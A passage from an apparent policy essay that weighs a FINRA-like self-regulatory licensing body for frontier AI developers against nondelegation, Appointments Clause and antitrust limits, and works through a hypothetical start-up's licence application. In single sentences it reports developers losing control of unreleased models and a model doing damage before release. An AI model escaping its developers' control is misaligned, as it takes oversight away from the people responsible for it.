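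Lesser penalties are subject to the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional limit on giving government power to private groups. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, explains that courts let private bodies help regulate an industry if public officials keep the final authority. A voluntary testing guide raises little difficulty, but a decision to fine a company or exclude it from the market needs much closer government control, as FINRA found when it tried to expel Alpine Securities. Similar lawsuits have challenged the private authority that polices American horse racing.

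Frazier, a legal scholar, argues that a loosely supervised private regulator uses public power without answering to the public, while tight supervision brings back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. His example is the SEC. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted stock exchanges to take the lead while the government kept a loaded "shotgun" behind the door. The exchanges' self-regulation turned out to have gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to change their rules and review their punishments.

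To deal with the dilemma, Frazier would have several private bodies test models, each specialising in one danger such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would answer to a federal agency that already had expertise in the field. Either only the agency could exclude a developer, or a private body's decision to exclude one would take effect only after the agency had promptly reviewed it. Frazier acknowledges that developers might look for the easiest examiner, as some provincial doctors did in the eighteenth century, and suggests a common minimum standard to limit this.

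Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, makes a more sweeping objection. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how officials who exercise federal power must be appointed, and FINRA's officers are not appointed that way. Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that Congress cannot copy it for AI. His foundation has made this argument to a court, but FINRA is still operating. If judges accepted the argument, they would object to the feature that attracts Thomas, a board that the president does not control.

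Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is another obstacle. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats it as the central legal limit on self-regulation in AI. The Supreme Court's decision in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) shows why, and the facts of the case closely resemble the College's history. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. When people without dental licences began whitening teeth at low prices, dentists complained, and the board sent at least 47 letters telling the unlicensed providers to stop.

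In the dentists' case, the court held that a state board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A national body for AI would instead need Congress to write an exemption into federal law. The case still gives Congress a good reason to make any exemption conditional on active supervision, because the dentists acted as competitors even while they held official titles.

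### The dispute over developer control

Supporters of developer control first argue that developers have knowledge regulators lack. Much of what a regulator needs to know about training methods is either secret or unwritten and known only to the people who do the work. Kevin Frazier's paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), calls the government's shortage of expertise and slow procedures part of a "serious argument" for delegating power to private experts. But it warns that the argument is incomplete because such schemes have failed repeatedly.

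A licensing body run by AI developers would have the advantage of speed. Under FINRA's system, as Thomas describes it, a minor rule change takes effect as soon as it is published, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. An AI body could update its tests the same way when the old ones became too easy for new models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports creating such a body for this reason, although the newspaper had published an article a year earlier that argued for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies.

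Thomas also expects rivals to watch one another, because each rule burdens some developers more than others and so some company will always want it enforced. Rivals do make good informants. Practitioners often reported one another to the College, and a developer's engineers might spot a dangerous shortcut that a civil servant would miss. But a company can report a competitor to a regulator without helping to decide the competitor's case.

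Thomas's argument about competition has the same limit. If every developer had to test carefully, none would lose customers by doing so, but a government agency could impose that rule too. His case for giving the industry a large role depends more on his doubt that Congress will ever pay government engineers enough or let an agency move quickly.

In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and nineteen other organisations say that developers have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The letter calls for compulsory, independent audits and binding government standards. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us ...*, similarly concludes from the history of finance that industry bodies should have a narrow role and should not replace public oversight. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026), his colleague at the Roosevelt Institute, objects that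 companies are warning the public about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves.

Thomas's July design partly addresses these criticisms by giving the supervising agency the final say over the rules. The remaining disagreement is largely about who writes the first draft, which matters because the SEC rarely edits the rules that its private regulators propose. ARI also wants the government to check developers at first, because there is not yet a market of private inspectors able to do it.

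It is harder to tell whether incumbents would use the rules to keep others out. Thomas thinks the danger is small because frontier developers already spend billions of dollars on computing power, so the cost of obeying safety rules would deter few of them. That is reasonable while training stays so expensive. If training became cheaper, more companies could compete at the frontier, but a fixed compliance cost would be a greater barrier to them. For example, a cost of $20 million would add 2% to a $1 billion training budget but 20% to a $100 million one.

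Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to handle complicated certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it harder. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's plan, as did Altman and Elon Musk, who are usually bitter rivals. George Stigler would have found such agreement suspicious, but it could also reflect a shared belief that the technology is dangerous.

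Under Thomas's design, companies that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have to follow the supervising agency's rules but could not take part in the self-regulatory organisation. Foreign developers would have no vote either. Thomas replies that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they did not write, and that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for some tests. His reply is convincing for secret tests of hacking ability, but it doesn't explain why an American company that deploys a free model should have no say while the sellers of competing models do. The College's licentiates complained of much the same thing, though unlike these companies they had at least been admitted as members of a lower rank.

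Incumbents may also control what a newcomer needs to buy. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue for a new expert agency partly because AI depends on cloud computing, data and other markets that a few large technology companies dominate. Google and Microsoft both develop AI models and rent computing power to other developers. The College once had apothecaries swear not to make up medicines for physicians outside the College. A licensing body could similarly ask cloud companies to refuse developers it had not approved, which would be far more effective than a fine.

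### An able newcomer asks to train

Suppose Congress has made a training licence compulsory, and a start-up with forty engineers wants to train a model slightly above the 10²⁶ threshold. The start-up has a new training method that it believes makes models easier to control, and it has reserved 29,000 chips for about $1 million a day. Its security is good, and its staff can stop the run within minutes.

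Under a body built like the College, the start-up applies to four examiners elected by the licensed developers. They ask for its full training plan, which reveals its best idea to its competitors. They also question it about the safety methods their own companies use. The start-up has read about these methods but uses different ones, and the examiners tell it to study them and return in six months. Keeping its chips reserved for those six months costs about $180 million.

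As a compromise, the examiners also offer to let the start-up train now, without a vote, if it pays a yearly fee and hires a member company to supervise the work. The College made similar offers. John Banister's licence, for example, required him to call in a fellow for his most serious cases. An outside supervisor might well catch a mistake, but would also learn what the newcomer knew.

If the start-up refuses and begins training anyway, the body fines it, keeps the money and asks cloud companies to cut off its access to chips. The start-up can sue, and a court might agree that the examiners exceeded their powers. But the ruling could come years after the punishment, as it did for Bonham, and the start-up would probably have run out of money by then.

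Now suppose the start-up applies to a supervised body with the seven independent and five industry governors described earlier. Permanent staff check the plan against a short published list of requirements that the supervising agency has approved, and nobody from a competing developer sees the plan. The staff have 30 days to decide and must give written reasons if they refuse. The start-up passes and joins as a voting member. It must pause partway through training to test the unfinished model, and must test the finished model before its own employees use it.

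The supervised body could still get the decision wrong. Suppose the staff refuse the start-up because they do not understand its new method. All five industry governors and two independents vote against the start-up, so the board upholds the refusal. The start-up appeals to the agency, which has 45 days to decide and overrules the board. The process takes 75 days and costs $75 million in reserved chips, which is less than half the cost of the College-style delay but possibly enough to ruin a small company.

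Frazier suggests that Congress decide in advance whether a developer may release a model under temporary safeguards during an appeal. A similar rule for training could let the start-up begin a smaller run on isolated computers while it waited. Allowing full-scale training would be riskier, because a model can do damage before anyone releases it, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

Both bodies should refuse the start-up if it is careless, for example if a thief could copy its model with one stolen password. The College-style examiners might notice the weakness faster because they deal with similar attacks at work. But they would again be refusing a competitor, and without published requirements or written reasons, nobody outside could tell this refusal from the first.
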